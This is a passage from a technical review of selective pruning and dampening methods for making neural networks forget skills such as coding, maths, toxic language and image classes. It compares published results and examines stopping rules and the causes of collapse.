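With the settings Foster and colleagues used, SSD is close to pruning. SSD selects a weight only if the ratio of the weight's forget importance to its overall importance is above $\alpha$, so each selected weight is multiplied by a factor below $\lambda/\alpha$. For ResNet-18, a small image network, they set $\alpha$ to 10 and $\lambda$ to 1 on the CIFAR collections of small photographs, so every selected weight lost more than 90% of its size. For a collection of celebrity faces, they set $\alpha$ to 50 and $\lambda$ to 0.1, so every selected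 weight lost more than 99.8%.

SSD was also selective, changing only 1.7% of ResNet-18's parameters to make it forget the rocket class of CIFAR-100. The model's accuracy on rockets fell from 80.9% to zero, while its accuracy on the other 99 classes fell from 76.3% to 74.5%. Foster and colleagues warn that the method does not guarantee forgetting, and that without a repair step, too many forgetting requests will reduce a model's general accuracy.

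The same rule would apply to neurons. The engineer could multiply the output column of a neuron with score $s$ by $\min(\lambda/s,\,1)$. With $\lambda=1$, a neuron ten times as active on code as on prose would keep a tenth of its output.

### Dampening neurons that detect toxicity

*Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) introduces AurA, a method that sets the amount of dampening without any constants to tune. It treats each neuron as a detector of toxic language. For each of 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments, it records the neuron's highest value on any token, measured before the activation function. It then calculates the AUROC, the probability that a random toxic comment gets a higher value than a random non-toxic one. The AUROC is 0.5 for a useless detector and 1 for a perfect one.

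AurA leaves neurons with an AUROC of 0.5 or less unchanged and multiplies the others by

$$1-2(\text{AUROC}-0.5).$$

An AUROC of 0.6 gives a factor of 0.8, 0.75 gives 0.5, and 0.95 gives 0.1. The engineer can multiply the neuron's input weights and bias by this factor in advance, so AurA also adds no computation at run time. This scales the activation exactly in a ReLU layer but only roughly with GELU, where halving an input of 2.0 cuts the activation from 1.95 to 0.84, a reduction of 57% instead of 50%. Scaling the output weights instead would be exact for any activation function.

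Suau and colleagues compared AurA with zeroing, using the same AUROC ranking to choose which neurons to zero. They had the models continue prompts and used a classifier to rate the continuations for toxicity. For zeroing, they report the number of neurons that reduced toxicity most while raising perplexity on Wikipedia by less than 2.

| Model | Toxicity: original | Toxicity: zeroing | Toxicity: AurA | Perplexity: original | Perplexity: zeroing | Perplexity: AurA |
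|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.346 | 0.180 | 9.00 | 8.99 | 9.52 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.290 | 0.187 | 5.98 | 6.04 | 6.32 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.379 | 0.131 | 0.218 | 5.98 | 7.92 | 7.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.103 | 0.173 | 6.24 | 6.78 | 6.96 |

AurA clearly beat zeroing on Falcon and MPT, but zeroing reduced toxicity more on Llama 2 and Mistral, with slightly lower perplexity. Zeroing lowered Llama 2's scores on common-sense questions by about four points, while AurA barely changed them. In Mistral, neither method changed those scores by more than 0.3 points, so zeroing looks like the better choice there. Suau and colleagues point out that Mistral, like Llama 2, has gated layers, and leave the effect of architecture to future work. Gated layers are now the norm, so their results give little reason to prefer dampening in current models.

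The case for dampening is stronger when the engineer isn't sure how many neurons to edit. On MPT-7B, zeroing more than about 2,000 neurons raised both perplexity and toxicity. Multiplying the neurons by 0.5 instead allowed up to about 4,000 to be edited, and the best setting cut toxicity by a factor of 2.3 and raised perplexity by 0.92. AurA cut toxicity by a factor of 1.8 and raised perplexity by 0.34. Editing random neurons raised perplexity and barely affected toxicity, so the choice of neurons mattered as well as the number.

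Proportional dampening also makes it possible to edit many neurons without severe damage to the model. Zeroing every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 pushed perplexity above 1,000, and so did multiplying them all by the best single factor. AurA edits the same neurons without such damage because most of them are only slightly better than chance at detecting the target, so they keep nearly all of their activation.

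### An edit of fixed size

SSD's threshold doesn't fix in advance how many weights will change. *UnAct* (Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is dangerous when the forget set is small, because importance estimates from a few images are noisy and can push far too many weights over the threshold. Its method always edits a set fraction of units. Like SSD, it was tested only on image classifiers.

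UnAct uses only the images of the class to be forgotten, with no labels, gradients or retain set. In ResNet-18, it works as follows:

1. Run the images through the network and average the activation of each of the 512 channels in the last block.
2. Select the channels at or above a chosen percentile.
3. Multiply the selected channels' incoming and outgoing weights by a factor between 0 and 1.
4. Score the edited network again and repeat, for up to 20 rounds.

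At the 99th percentile, each round selects six channels, so 20 rounds can alter at most 120 of the 512 channels, however many images there are.

Muizz and colleagues compared each edited network with one retrained without the forgotten class. They measured the distance between the two by adding the gap in accuracy on that class to the gap on the other classes. UnAct and SSD both came close to the retrained network when every image of the class was available.

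| Dataset | UnAct, whole class | SSD, whole class | UnAct, five images | SSD, five images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 89.85 |
| CIFAR-20 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 72.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.15 | 0.50 | 1.37 | 46.14 |

With five images, SSD destroyed the network on some classes and hardly forgot others, even though it still used parameter importances computed on the entire training set. Choosing a new $\alpha$ for five images, using the retrained network as a guide, reduced its distance on CIFAR-10 only to 87.47.

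SSD's threshold is also hard to transfer between datasets. The best $\alpha$ was 8 on CIFAR-10, 15 on CIFAR-20 and 50 on CIFAR-100. Muizz and colleagues conclude that an importance ratio means different things on different models. One reason is probably that the dataset used to measure overall importance includes the forget set. This overlap limits the ratio, as code left in the retain set does. If the forget set makes up a share $c$ of the training data, the limit is $1/c$, or 10 for one class of CIFAR-10. In the experiments, an $\alpha$ of 8 could bring SSD within 0.29 points of retraining, while an $\alpha$ of 10 left the class almost intact. On CIFAR-20, where the limit is 20, SSD worked at 15 and failed at 20. The limit is only approximate in practice because the program averages gradients in batches. An engineer should either keep $\alpha$ well below $1/c$ or leave the forget set out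 when measuring overall importance.

Whether UnAct or SSD did better depended on the dataset. When Muizz and colleagues removed five classes from CIFAR-10 one after another, SSD's accuracy on the classes it was meant to forget climbed back to 76.1%, compared with 0.3% for UnAct. On CIFAR-20, UnAct also kept the classes forgotten, but its accuracy on the remaining ones fell to 70.1%, while SSD's stayed at 85.7%. SSD did better on CIFAR-100, where it forgot the classes and retained 77.1% accuracy on the others, compared with 70.8% for UnAct.

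The distance measure is also easy to satisfy. Blocking only the class's output scored 0.09 on CIFAR-10, about as well as UnAct. After every method, a simple classifier could still pick out the forgotten class from the network's internal features. It could do almost as well on a network retrained without the class, so this doesn't prove that the knowledge remained. But both edited networks relearned the class much faster than the retrained network learned it.

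UnAct's lack of a retain set would be a serious weakness in a language model, because many of the neurons most active on code handle spaces and brackets. Even in a vision transformer, scoring neurons by activation left the target class almost intact, so Muizz and colleagues had to score each neuron by its contribution to the class's output instead. UnAct's fixed edit size is more useful for selective pruning. Removing the top 2% of neurons already fixes the size of the edit, but removing every neuron with a score above 5 does not.

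### One large step or many small ones

The engineer can delete all the chosen neurons at once, using scores from the intact model, or delete a few at a time, rescoring the remaining neurons after each round. Pochinkov and Schoots mostly use the second method, rescoring before each 2% step, because other parts of a model may take over the function of a deleted part.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, saw this in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it prompts that test factual knowledge, such as which sport an athlete plays, and measured how much each layer contributed to the model's top answer. They then replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on unrelated prompts. In one example, disabling layer 18's attention this way made layer 20's attention contribute much more to the original answer. The other attention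 layers hardly changed, but several later feed-forward layers that had been lowering the answer's score lowered it by less.

The repair was only partial, so disabling a layer still hurt the answer on average. McGrath and colleagues were surprised to find any repair in a model trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the effect in several model families but describes it as imperfect and noisy.

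Layers also react to each other in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to each token's vector. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous one had added. The exceptions were GPT-2 and Phi. Changing the strength of a layer's output made the next layer adjust its correction to match.

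Both findings imply that scores from the intact model go out of date as pruning proceeds. A backup neuron may become more active on code once the original is gone, which would raise its score. A neuron that fired on code mainly to cancel an earlier layer's output may become less active, and deleting it would then achieve little. Scoring again would catch both changes. However, McGrath and colleagues disabled a whole attention layer, which is very different from deleting 2% of the feed-forward neurons throughout a model, so it is unclear how much repair pruning would trigger.

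The direct evidence for repeated pruning is weak. Pochinkov and Schoots describe it as slightly better in their main text, but the results in their appendix are less clear. When they pruned OPT-1.3B both repeatedly and in a single step, the single step was slightly ahead at first, by an amount close to the statistical error. After heavier pruning, the single-step version's accuracy on code sometimes rose unexpectedly as they deleted more neurons. Perhaps some of those neurons had been suppressing correct predictions, as the late feed-forward layers did in McGrath's model.

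UnAct's experiments also suggest that the total size of the edit matters more than the number of steps. On CIFAR-10, one round at the 99th percentile left the network 89.96 points from a retrained one, and 20 rounds reduced the gap to 0.08. But a single round at the 75th percentile, which weakens about a quarter of the channels, reduced it to 0.15. On CIFAR-100, the best setting used one round.

Repeating the scoring also takes more compute. With 100,000 predictions on each dataset, scoring once takes 200,000 predictions, and scoring before each of 50 steps takes 10 million. A single step is therefore a reasonable first attempt for a light edit. Repeating makes more sense for a heavy edit, where the intact model's scores are least reliable.

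With any method, it is worth testing the model at several edit sizes, because the damage can increase suddenly. In Llama-2-7B, Pochinkov and Schoots removed 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons per step. One step did almost no harm, but after two, the model's accuracy on MMLU had dropped to zero and its perplexity exceeded 100,000. Saving a copy of the weights before each step lets the engineer undo it.

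### When to stop

In their experiments, Pochinkov and Schoots pruned until no neurons were left, which is useful for research but leaves no working model. For practical use, they suggest stopping when accuracy on the retain set has fallen by a chosen amount, or when accuracy on the forget set has fallen far enough. A third option is to stop where selectivity is greatest. These rules can give very different models, as an invented run shows. The unpruned model starts at 70% accuracy on code and 50% on prose.

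| Step | Neurons removed | Drop on code (points) | Drop on prose (points) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 8.0 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 4% | 18.0 | 0.9 | 17.1 |
| 3 | 6% | 29.0 | 1.7 | 27.3 |
| 4 | 8% | 39.0 | 3.2 | 35.8 |
| 5 | 10% | 48.0 | 6.5 | 41.5 |
| 6 | 12% | 55.0 | 12.0 | 43.0 |
| 7 | 14% | 59.0 | 19.5 | 39.5 |

If the drop in accuracy on prose is capped at one point, the run stops at step 2, when the model still predicts code fairly well. If the target is to halve accuracy on code, a drop of 35 points, the run stops at step 4. Selectivity peaks at step 6, but by then the model has lost almost a quarter of its accuracy on prose.

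The peak of selectivity is a poor place to stop because this rule gives a point lost on prose no more weight than a point lost on code. Between steps 5 and 6, the model loses 7.0 more points on code and 5.5 more on prose, which counts as an improvement under the rule. If a point of prose is worth four points of code, the engineer can maximise the drop on code minus four times the drop on prose, which selects step 4.

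A cap on retain loss is the natural choice when the model has to remain useful. Pochinkov and Schoots used one to reduce toxicity in GPT-2 Large. They removed 0.5% of the attention neurons at a time until perplexity on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.5, which took 13 steps. A cap does not guarantee forgetting, so if the skill is dangerous, the engineer also needs a forget target. If no step meets both conditions, pruning has failed for that model and those data. In the invented run, no step lowers the code score by 35 points while lowering the prose score by less than one.

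Foster and colleagues argue that forgetting should ideally produce a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data, and that zero accuracy can go too far. A classifier that recognises other aircraft but calls a Boeing a mushroom reveals that someone has tampered with it. A language model that had never seen code would still predict some spaces, brackets and English comments correctly, so driving its next-token accuracy on code to zero would destroy more than the coding skill. Testing whether the model can still write working programs gives a more meaningful target.

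The forget measure can also be misleading when the model starts to break down. In OPT-1.3B, pruning reduced the share of toxic comments and kept it low, but the average toxicity score could rise again with much more pruning. Pochinkov and Schoots attributed a similar rise in Llama 2 to garbled text. A forget target should therefore always be paired with a check of the model's performance on ordinary text.

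Retraining a large model to find the right stopping point is usually too expensive, but it may not be necessary. For image classes, Muizz and colleagues kept only the settings that reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, then picked the one with the highest accuracy on the rest. This gave the same setting as a comparison with retrained networks in eight of nine cases. For a skill, the equivalent is to set a forget target and take the step that meets it with the least damage to the retain set, which is step 4 in the table.

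If a step overshoots, the engineer can restore the previous copy and continue in smaller steps, perhaps 0.5% instead of 2%. It is best to choose the stopping point using one sample of text and report results on another.

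## Results on coding, mathematics, toxicity and image classes

### Coding

Pochinkov and Schoots removed coding ability from OPT, Galactica, Pythia and RoBERTa models of several sizes, released between 2019 and 2023. The largest had just under 7 billion parameters. In each run they deleted feed-forward neurons in 50 steps of 2%, as in their comparison with attention neurons, and measured both next-token accuracy and perplexity.

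Pruning reduced accuracy more on code than on the Pile in all the models. In OPT-6.7B, accuracy on code fell by around 35% of its starting value when accuracy on the Pile fell by 5%, and by around 80% when accuracy on the Pile fell by 20%. If OPT-6.7B started at about the same accuracy as OPT-1.3B (70.5% on code and 51.3% on the Pile), the lighter edit would leave it at 46% on code and 49% on the Pile, and the heavier one at 14% and 41%. After the lighter edit, the model would still predict code about as well as it predicts the Pile, so it would not have forgotten how to code. The heavier edit removes most of the accuracy on code but noticeably harms performance on everything else.

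The separation looks larger when measured by perplexity. In the same model, perplexity rose 64-fold on code and doubled on the Pile. But perplexity is exponential in the loss, which rose by 4.16 on code and 0.69 on the Pile, a ratio of six to one. Doubling perplexity on ordinary text is also a lot of damage for a model that is meant to remain usable.

Pruning could also do the reverse and lower accuracy on the Pile more than on code. Some neurons must therefore matter more for general text than for code, and coding is not just an extra skill on top of a shared core. Pruning was less selective in the smaller models and in Pythia. Pochinkov and Schoots do not explain the effect of size, but a small model has fewer neurons, so perhaps more of them have to serve several functions.

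### Why Python is harder to remove

To test the method on two similar skills, Pochinkov and Schoots tried to make models forget Python while keeping their general coding ability. Pruning separated Python from code less well than it separated code from the Pile. They don't explain why, but there are two likely reasons.

Part of the problem is that the retain set, a mixture of programming languages, includes Python. Like the code left in the Pile, this overlap makes the separation look worse than it is, because any drop in Python performance also counts as a drop on the retain set. The overlap probably isn't the whole explanation, since it barely changes the order of the neurons.

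The more important reason is probably that programming languages have much in common. A neuron that fires on function calls will fire on both Python and JavaScript, so it scores high when the retain set is prose but near 1 when the retain set is other code. Removing Python therefore depends on neurons specific to Python, and there may not be many.

*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) looked for such neurons in Llama 3.1. It used a measure called language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. For each neuron, one takes the share of tokens on which it fires in each language, rescales these shares so that they add up to 1, and calculates

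$$H=-\sum_{\ell} p_\ell \log p_\ell,$$

where $p_\ell$ is the rescaled share for language $\ell$. A neuron that fires in only one language has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally often in all of them has the highest possible entropy. The search found language-specific neurons for most languages but not for Java or C#, which closely resemble other languages in the set. How well a language can be cut out seems to depend on how close its nearest relatives are.

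Human languages show a similar pattern. In *Neuron Specialization*, Tan, Wu and Monz (2024) trained a translation model on 30 languages from five families and recorded which feed-forward neurons were active for each. Languages from the same family tended to share more neurons, even Arabic and Hebrew, which have different scripts. Maltese overlapped with the Romance languages, from which it has borrowed vocabulary. They deleted no neurons, so the analysis only shows that related languages activate more of the same neurons. Still, deleting the neurons most active on Spanish would probably hurt performance on Italian.

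### Predicting code and writing programs

The neurons specific to Python may also be the wrong ones to remove. They might respond to words such as "def" and "self", while the neurons that process loops and logic might be shared across all programming languages. Deleting the Python-specific neurons would lower next-token accuracy on Python files but might not reduce the model's ability to interpret programs.

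Next-token accuracy is a poor measure of programming ability in general. The 50 most common tokens in Pochinkov and Schoots's Python sample include spaces, line breaks, brackets and the word "License", presumably from copyright notices at the top of files. A model can get better or worse at predicting these without any change in its ability to program. But pruning was slightly more selective when they measured accuracy without the 50 most common tokens, so the loss was not confined to punctuation and boilerplate.

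Even so, the drop in accuracy could understate or overstate the loss of coding ability. A program usually fails if any important token is wrong, so a modest drop in accuracy could mean a large loss of ability. If a function has 50 tokens that must be right, a model that gets each one right 99% of the time completes the function 61% of the time, but at 97% per token it does so only 22% of the time. On the other hand, next-token accuracy counts a sensible variable name as an error if the original programmer chose a different one, so some of the measured drop may not affect whether programs run.

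Pruning for code may remove what the model knows about programming, or only its ability to handle text laid out as code. Pochinkov and Schoots raise this question but leave it to future work. The Mistral experiments are a reason to take the second possibility seriously, since pruning for legal opinions left the model's answers to law questions unchanged.

A few extra tests would help show whether pruning removes knowledge of coding or only the syntax. One can ask the pruned model to write short functions, run them, and then ask it in plain English what a given function returns or how to sort a list. A model that fails to write working functions but answers the questions correctly has lost the syntax and kept much of the knowledge. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) does part of this. It disables the neurons it identifies with one programming language, has the model generate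 code, and checks whether performance drops sharply in that language but changes little in others.

### Mathematics

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, measured whether edited models could still solve problems. Their method, MathNeuro, prunes single weights instead of neurons. It borrows its measure of importance from Wanda, a method for shrinking models, which multiplies the size of a weight by the activity of its input:

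$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\sum_{k=1}^{N}\lVert X_j^k\rVert_2.$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight from input $j$ to output $i$, and $\lVert X_j^k\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the input's squared values over the tokens of sample $k$. Wanda deletes the weights with the lowest scores. MathNeuro does the opposite:

1. Score every weight in the attention and feed-forward layers on maths problems, and again on a general task.
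2. In each layer, list the top $K$% of weights for maths and the top $K$% for the general task.
3. Set to zero the weights that are on the maths list but not on the general list.

The general task is either RACE, a reading comprehension test, or MMLU. Like selective pruning, the method needs only ordinary predictions.

MathNeuro compares two lists of weights, which is different from ranking weights by the ratio of their maths score to their general score. In that ratio, $|W_{ij}|$ would cancel and leave only the relative activity of the input. The inputs to a feed-forward output matrix are neurons, so ranking by the ratio would be much like selective pruning with the root mean square. With two lists, the size of the weight matters. Suppose a weight needs a score of 1.0 to make either list, and a neuron's total activity is 10 on maths and 4 on general text. An output weight of 0.05 scores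 0.5 and 0.2, so it makes neither list. A weight of 0.15 scores 1.5 and 0.6, so it makes only the maths list and MathNeuro deletes it. A weight of 0.30 scores 3.0 and 1.2, so it makes both lists and MathNeuro keeps it. MathNeuro therefore keeps the largest weights of a neuron that is more active on maths, because they matter for general text too.

Raising $K$ doesn't always remove more of the skill, because the general list also grows and protects more weights. In Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell as $K$ rose to 5%, then levelled off, and began to recover above 10%.

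Christ and colleagues tested five models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2. They scored the weights on 500 samples from each dataset and tested the edited models on 200 GSM8K problems, repeating everything five times with different samples. MathNeuro eliminated maths performance in all five models. Accuracy on RACE and MMLU fell about as much as when they deleted the same number of random weights. Deleting every weight on the maths list, without using a general list to spare any, destroyed other abilities too. LAPE gave inconsistent results across models.

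In Llama 3.2 1B, the deleted weights made up 1.5% to 1.8% of the model and were spread roughly evenly over the layers. With 100 or more samples, about 95% of the selected weights were the same in two separate runs. The deletion also damaged performance on three maths tests not used to select the weights, but mostly preserved performance on tests of common sense and general language.

These results are impressive, but the harm to general ability is a little hard to judge. The edit did no more harm than random deletion, which shows that it was well targeted, but random deletion does some harm too. Christ and colleagues also tried eight values of $K$ and reported the best one, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

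The maths and general tests also require different kinds of answer. GSM8K needs several sentences of working, whereas RACE and MMLU are multiple choice. In one example, the pruned model repeated that Betty's grandparents had given her $15 until it ran out of space. It may have lost the ability to sustain a chain of reasoning on any subject. This is less likely because performance also fell on MathQA, which is multiple choice, and the pruned model could still write a coherent paragraph explaining a medical diagnosis. A stricter test would require long, reasoned answers to questions that involve no maths.

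The same search can also strengthen a skill. When Christ and colleagues multiplied the selected weights by a factor between 1.01 and 1.1 instead of deleting them, accuracy on GSM8K rose by 3 to 6 percentage points. Pochinkov and Schoots argued that their method is safer to publish than fine-tuning because it can isolate a capability but not improve it. MathNeuro's gains are small, but they suggest that methods of this kind can sometimes improve a capability.

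### Toxicity

To measure toxicity, Pochinkov and Schoots had each model write 1,000 continuations of the same prompt and rated them with the Detoxify classifier. The table shows each model's ratings before and after pruning.

| Model | Toxic outputs | Mean toxicity | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 3.5% → 0.3% | 0.08 → 0.02 | 18.0 → 18.5 | not tested |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.5% → 0.1% | 0.03 → 0.01 | 16.7 → 17.7 | not tested |
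| Llama-2-7B | 1.5% → 0.0% | 0.06 → 0.03 | 7.90 → 7.94 | 33.6% → 33.0% |

Pruning removed 6.5% of GPT-2's attention neurons and only 0.5% of OPT's, yet perplexity rose twice as much in OPT. In Llama, pruning removed 0.5% each of the attention and feed-forward neurons.

The starting rates are low, so the results depend on a small number of toxic outputs. If each figure comes from 1,000 outputs, GPT-2 went from 35 toxic outputs to 3, and Llama from 15 to none. These reductions are too large to be due to chance, but finding no toxic outputs in 1,000 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

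Llama also had a different prompt. The original, "I don't care if this is controversial", produced toxic text less than 1% of the time, so the researchers switched to "I swear, I just don't know if". This was a reasonable way to get something to measure, but it makes Llama's rates not comparable with GPT-2's. And with a single prompt per model, the results can't show what happens when someone tries to provoke the model.

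The MMLU result is only partly reassuring. Llama lost 0.6 points, but it started just 8.6 points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Pochinkov and Schoots compare pruning with task arithmetic, a fine-tuning method that trains a copy of the model on toxic text and subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original. In its developers' tests, task arithmetic reduced GPT-2 Large's toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% and raised perplexity by 0.5, the same increase as with pruning. The unedited model's toxicity and perplexity differed between the two sets of tests, so the conditions were not identical. Pruning looks about as good as task arithmetic here, but it is hard to conclude more from 3 toxic outputs with pruning and 8 with task arithmetic.

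### Image classes

Image classes are easier to test because the forget set is unambiguous and retraining without it is feasible. Pochinkov and Schoots found that a vision transformer's ability to recognise 56 classes of bird separated well from its ability to recognise the other ImageNet classes. They then removed single classes from a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 to compare pruning with other unlearning methods.

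One measure is a membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to predict whether a given image was in its training data. Models tend to be more confident about images they were trained on, and a simple classifier can learn to detect this. The figure is the percentage of forgotten images that the attack identifies as training data.

| Method | Rocket: other classes | Rocket: forgotten class | Rocket: attack | Mushroom: other classes | Mushroom: forgotten class | Mushroom: attack |
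|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 89.8% | 93.9% | 98.6% | 89.8% | 94.7% | 92.8% |
| Retraining | 90.1% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 90.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the other classes | 85.5% | 60.1% | 1.2% | 85.3% | 70.8% | 0.8% |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 88.9% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Selective pruning | 89.4% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 89.5% | 3.0% | 2.8% |

Selective pruning best preserved accuracy on the other classes, lowering it by at most 0.4 points. Three further methods left accuracy on those classes between 83.7% and 87.6%. Dampening removed the target class slightly more thoroughly, since pruning left 3% accuracy on mushrooms.

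The target is the attack's score on the retrained model, because the attack wrongly identifies some images as training data even when the model never saw them. On rockets, where the target was 3.2%, pruning (3.8%) came closer than dampening (0.8%), but on mushrooms it was further away. With only two classes and no error bars, the two methods are best treated as equal. The attack isn't enough on its own, because after fine-tuning it identified hardly any rockets as training data, but the model still recognised 60% of them.

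Later work has extended this kind of pruning to models that generate images. Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Forget-It-All*, pruned Stable Diffusion, which makes a picture by removing noise in many small steps. They compare the model's activity on a prompt that names the target, such as a golf ball on a table, with its activity on a prompt for the table alone. For each weight, they calculate a response from the size of the weight, the strength of its input, and how closely the input matches the output it feeds. The score is

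$$\max(0,\ \mu_c-\mu_b-\sigma_b),$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_b$ are the average responses with and without the target, and $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation without it. Subtracting $\sigma_b$ removes weights whose response to the background is erratic. The method then combines the scores over the denoising steps, so that a brief spike counts for less than a steady response.

To remove several targets at once, Deng and colleagues make a separate list of weights for each target. They delete every listed weight except those that appear on a large share of the lists, which they assume serve image generation in general. The other targets therefore act as a sort of retain set.

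The edit removed less than 0.3% of the weights. When it targeted ten classes of object, an independent classifier recognised the requested object in 1.9% of the images, down from 90.3%. A score for how well ordinary images match their captions fell from 31.4 to 29.6. On prompts that tend to produce explicit images, detections of exposed body parts fell from 743 to 32.

The side effects are clearer when the method targets only five of the ten classes. Recognition of those five fell from 86% to 2%, but recognition of the other five also fell, from 94% to about 76%. Deng and colleagues report that this was the best balance among the nine methods they compared. They also expect image quality to suffer as the number of targets grows into the hundreds, because more weights must be removed.

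### Biology, security and personal facts

Much of the interest in removing skills comes from worries about weapons and hacking. The usual test is WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. It comes with forget and retain texts on biology and cybersecurity. The retain texts cover the same subject as the forget texts but contain only safe material, so they should protect a model's ordinary knowledge of biology better than a general collection of texts would.

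Some methods apply the forget-and-retain comparison to the features of sparse autoencoders instead of to neurons. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes a 2024 method by Farrell and colleagues that picks features which fire often on the hazardous biology texts and rarely on the safe ones. Whenever such a feature is active, the method sets it to a negative value. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) intervenes only when the selected features are active enough across a whole passage to suggest that it is about the forbidden subject, which pruning can't do because it removes neurons for every input.

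*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) also works while the model runs, steering its activations away from the target knowledge. In Zephyr-7B, it reduced accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, just above the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%. MMLU is also multiple choice, so the drop on the cybersecurity questions can't be due to the model losing the ability to handle that format. The coding experiments lack this sort of control. But, as with CRU's gates, anyone who has the weights can run the model without the intervention.

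Most of the evidence on neuron pruning in newer models concerns facts about invented people, and it isn't encouraging. *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares its own method with MANU, the pruning method for models that handle images and text. The table shows accuracy on a benchmark of personal profiles, 5% of which form the forget set.

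| Model | Questions | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | with images | 39.2% → 36.0% | 37.7% → 34.5% |
| | text only | 49.6% → 30.8% | 47.2% → 34.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | with images | 56.8% → 56.0% | 51.6% → 52.1% |
| | text only | 50.4% → 48.8% | 52.6% → 52.2% |

MANU was somewhat selective on Qwen's text questions and not at all on its image questions. It hardly changed LLaVA, although MANU's developers had reported a 10.8-point fall on the forget set with the same model. Such a small change is a weak test of selectivity, and heavier pruning might have produced a clearer difference between the forget and retain sets.

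Li and colleagues' method combines pruning with training. It uses gradients to find chains of neurons that work together across layers, zeroes them, and then retrains only those neurons to disrupt performance on the forget set and restore it on the retain set. On image questions with Qwen, this reduced accuracy on the forget set from 39.2% to 4.8%. Without the retraining, accuracy on the forget set was 43.6%, higher than before the edit. Most of the forgetting therefore seems to have come from the retraining, even though the method used far more computation to choose neurons than an activation score needs.

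## Damage to general ability: causes, checks and alternatives

Selective pruning can ruin a whole model instead of removing one skill, as happened when Pochinkov and Schoots tried to make Llama-2-7B less toxic. The first pruning step did almost no harm, but the second raised perplexity above 100,000 and cut the MMLU score to zero. Guessing would have scored about 25%, so the model had probably stopped producing valid answers.

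Each step removed 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons. The collapse did not happen when the researchers pruned only attention neurons, so they attribute it to the feed-forward deletions. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers of 11,008 feed-forward neurons, or 352,256 in all. The model therefore collapsed after losing about 3,520 of them, but not after losing about 1,760.

Li, Sun and Weng saw a similar failure after far fewer deletions. They tried selective pruning on Gemma-2B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B. They used the maths problems in GSM8K as the forget set and the Python problems in MBPP as the retain set, then swapped them. Pruning removed maths ability and kept coding ability. When they tried to remove coding and keep maths, the models produced nonsense, even with 0.01% of the neurons deleted. Llama-3-8B has 458,752 feed-forward neurons (32 layers of 14,336),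 so 0.01% is about 46 neurons.

### A few neurons with enormous activations

Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that the second step deleted neurons with very large activations, and that this disrupted layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector before it enters a layer. They did not test this idea, but other researchers have since tested parts of it.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few entries in some tokens' vectors are thousands of times larger than the rest. In Llama-2-7B, the largest is around 2,000 and the median is about 0.2. These *massive activations* always appear in the same two entries, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. To test whether they matter, Sun and colleagues changed them in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run normally.

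| Massive activations | Llama-2-7B: perplexity | Llama-2-7B: accuracy | Llama-2-13B: perplexity | Llama-2-13B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The accuracy is an average over five tests on which guessing would score about 40%, so zeroing at most four numbers per text removed all measurable ability. Zeroing the same number of medium-sized activations did no harm. Fixing the massive activations at their average was also harmless, so the model evidently uses them as constants. In later layers, attention heads put most of their weight on the tokens with massive activations, and they retrieve nearly the same values from those tokens for any text.

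Those experiments changed entries of the token's vector, not neurons. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced massive activations to the neurons that produce them. In each of six models, it found one to three such neurons, all in one early feed-forward layer. It considered only three candidates per model, so there could be more. In Llama-2-7B, the neurons it found are 7890 and 10411 in the second layer.

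A single entry of the layer's input sets these neurons off. In a gated layer, both factors of a neuron's activation grow in proportion to a large input $x$, so the layer's output approaches

$$x^2\sum_j \alpha_j\,\omega_j,$$

where $\omega_j$ is neuron $j$'s output column scaled to length 1. For positive $x$, $\alpha_j$ is the column's original length times the neuron's gate and up weights for that input entry, or zero if the gate weight is negative. In Llama-3.2-1B, one neuron accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the squared $\alpha_j$. The input entry is about 8.8 on the first token, and the massive activations reach about 400.

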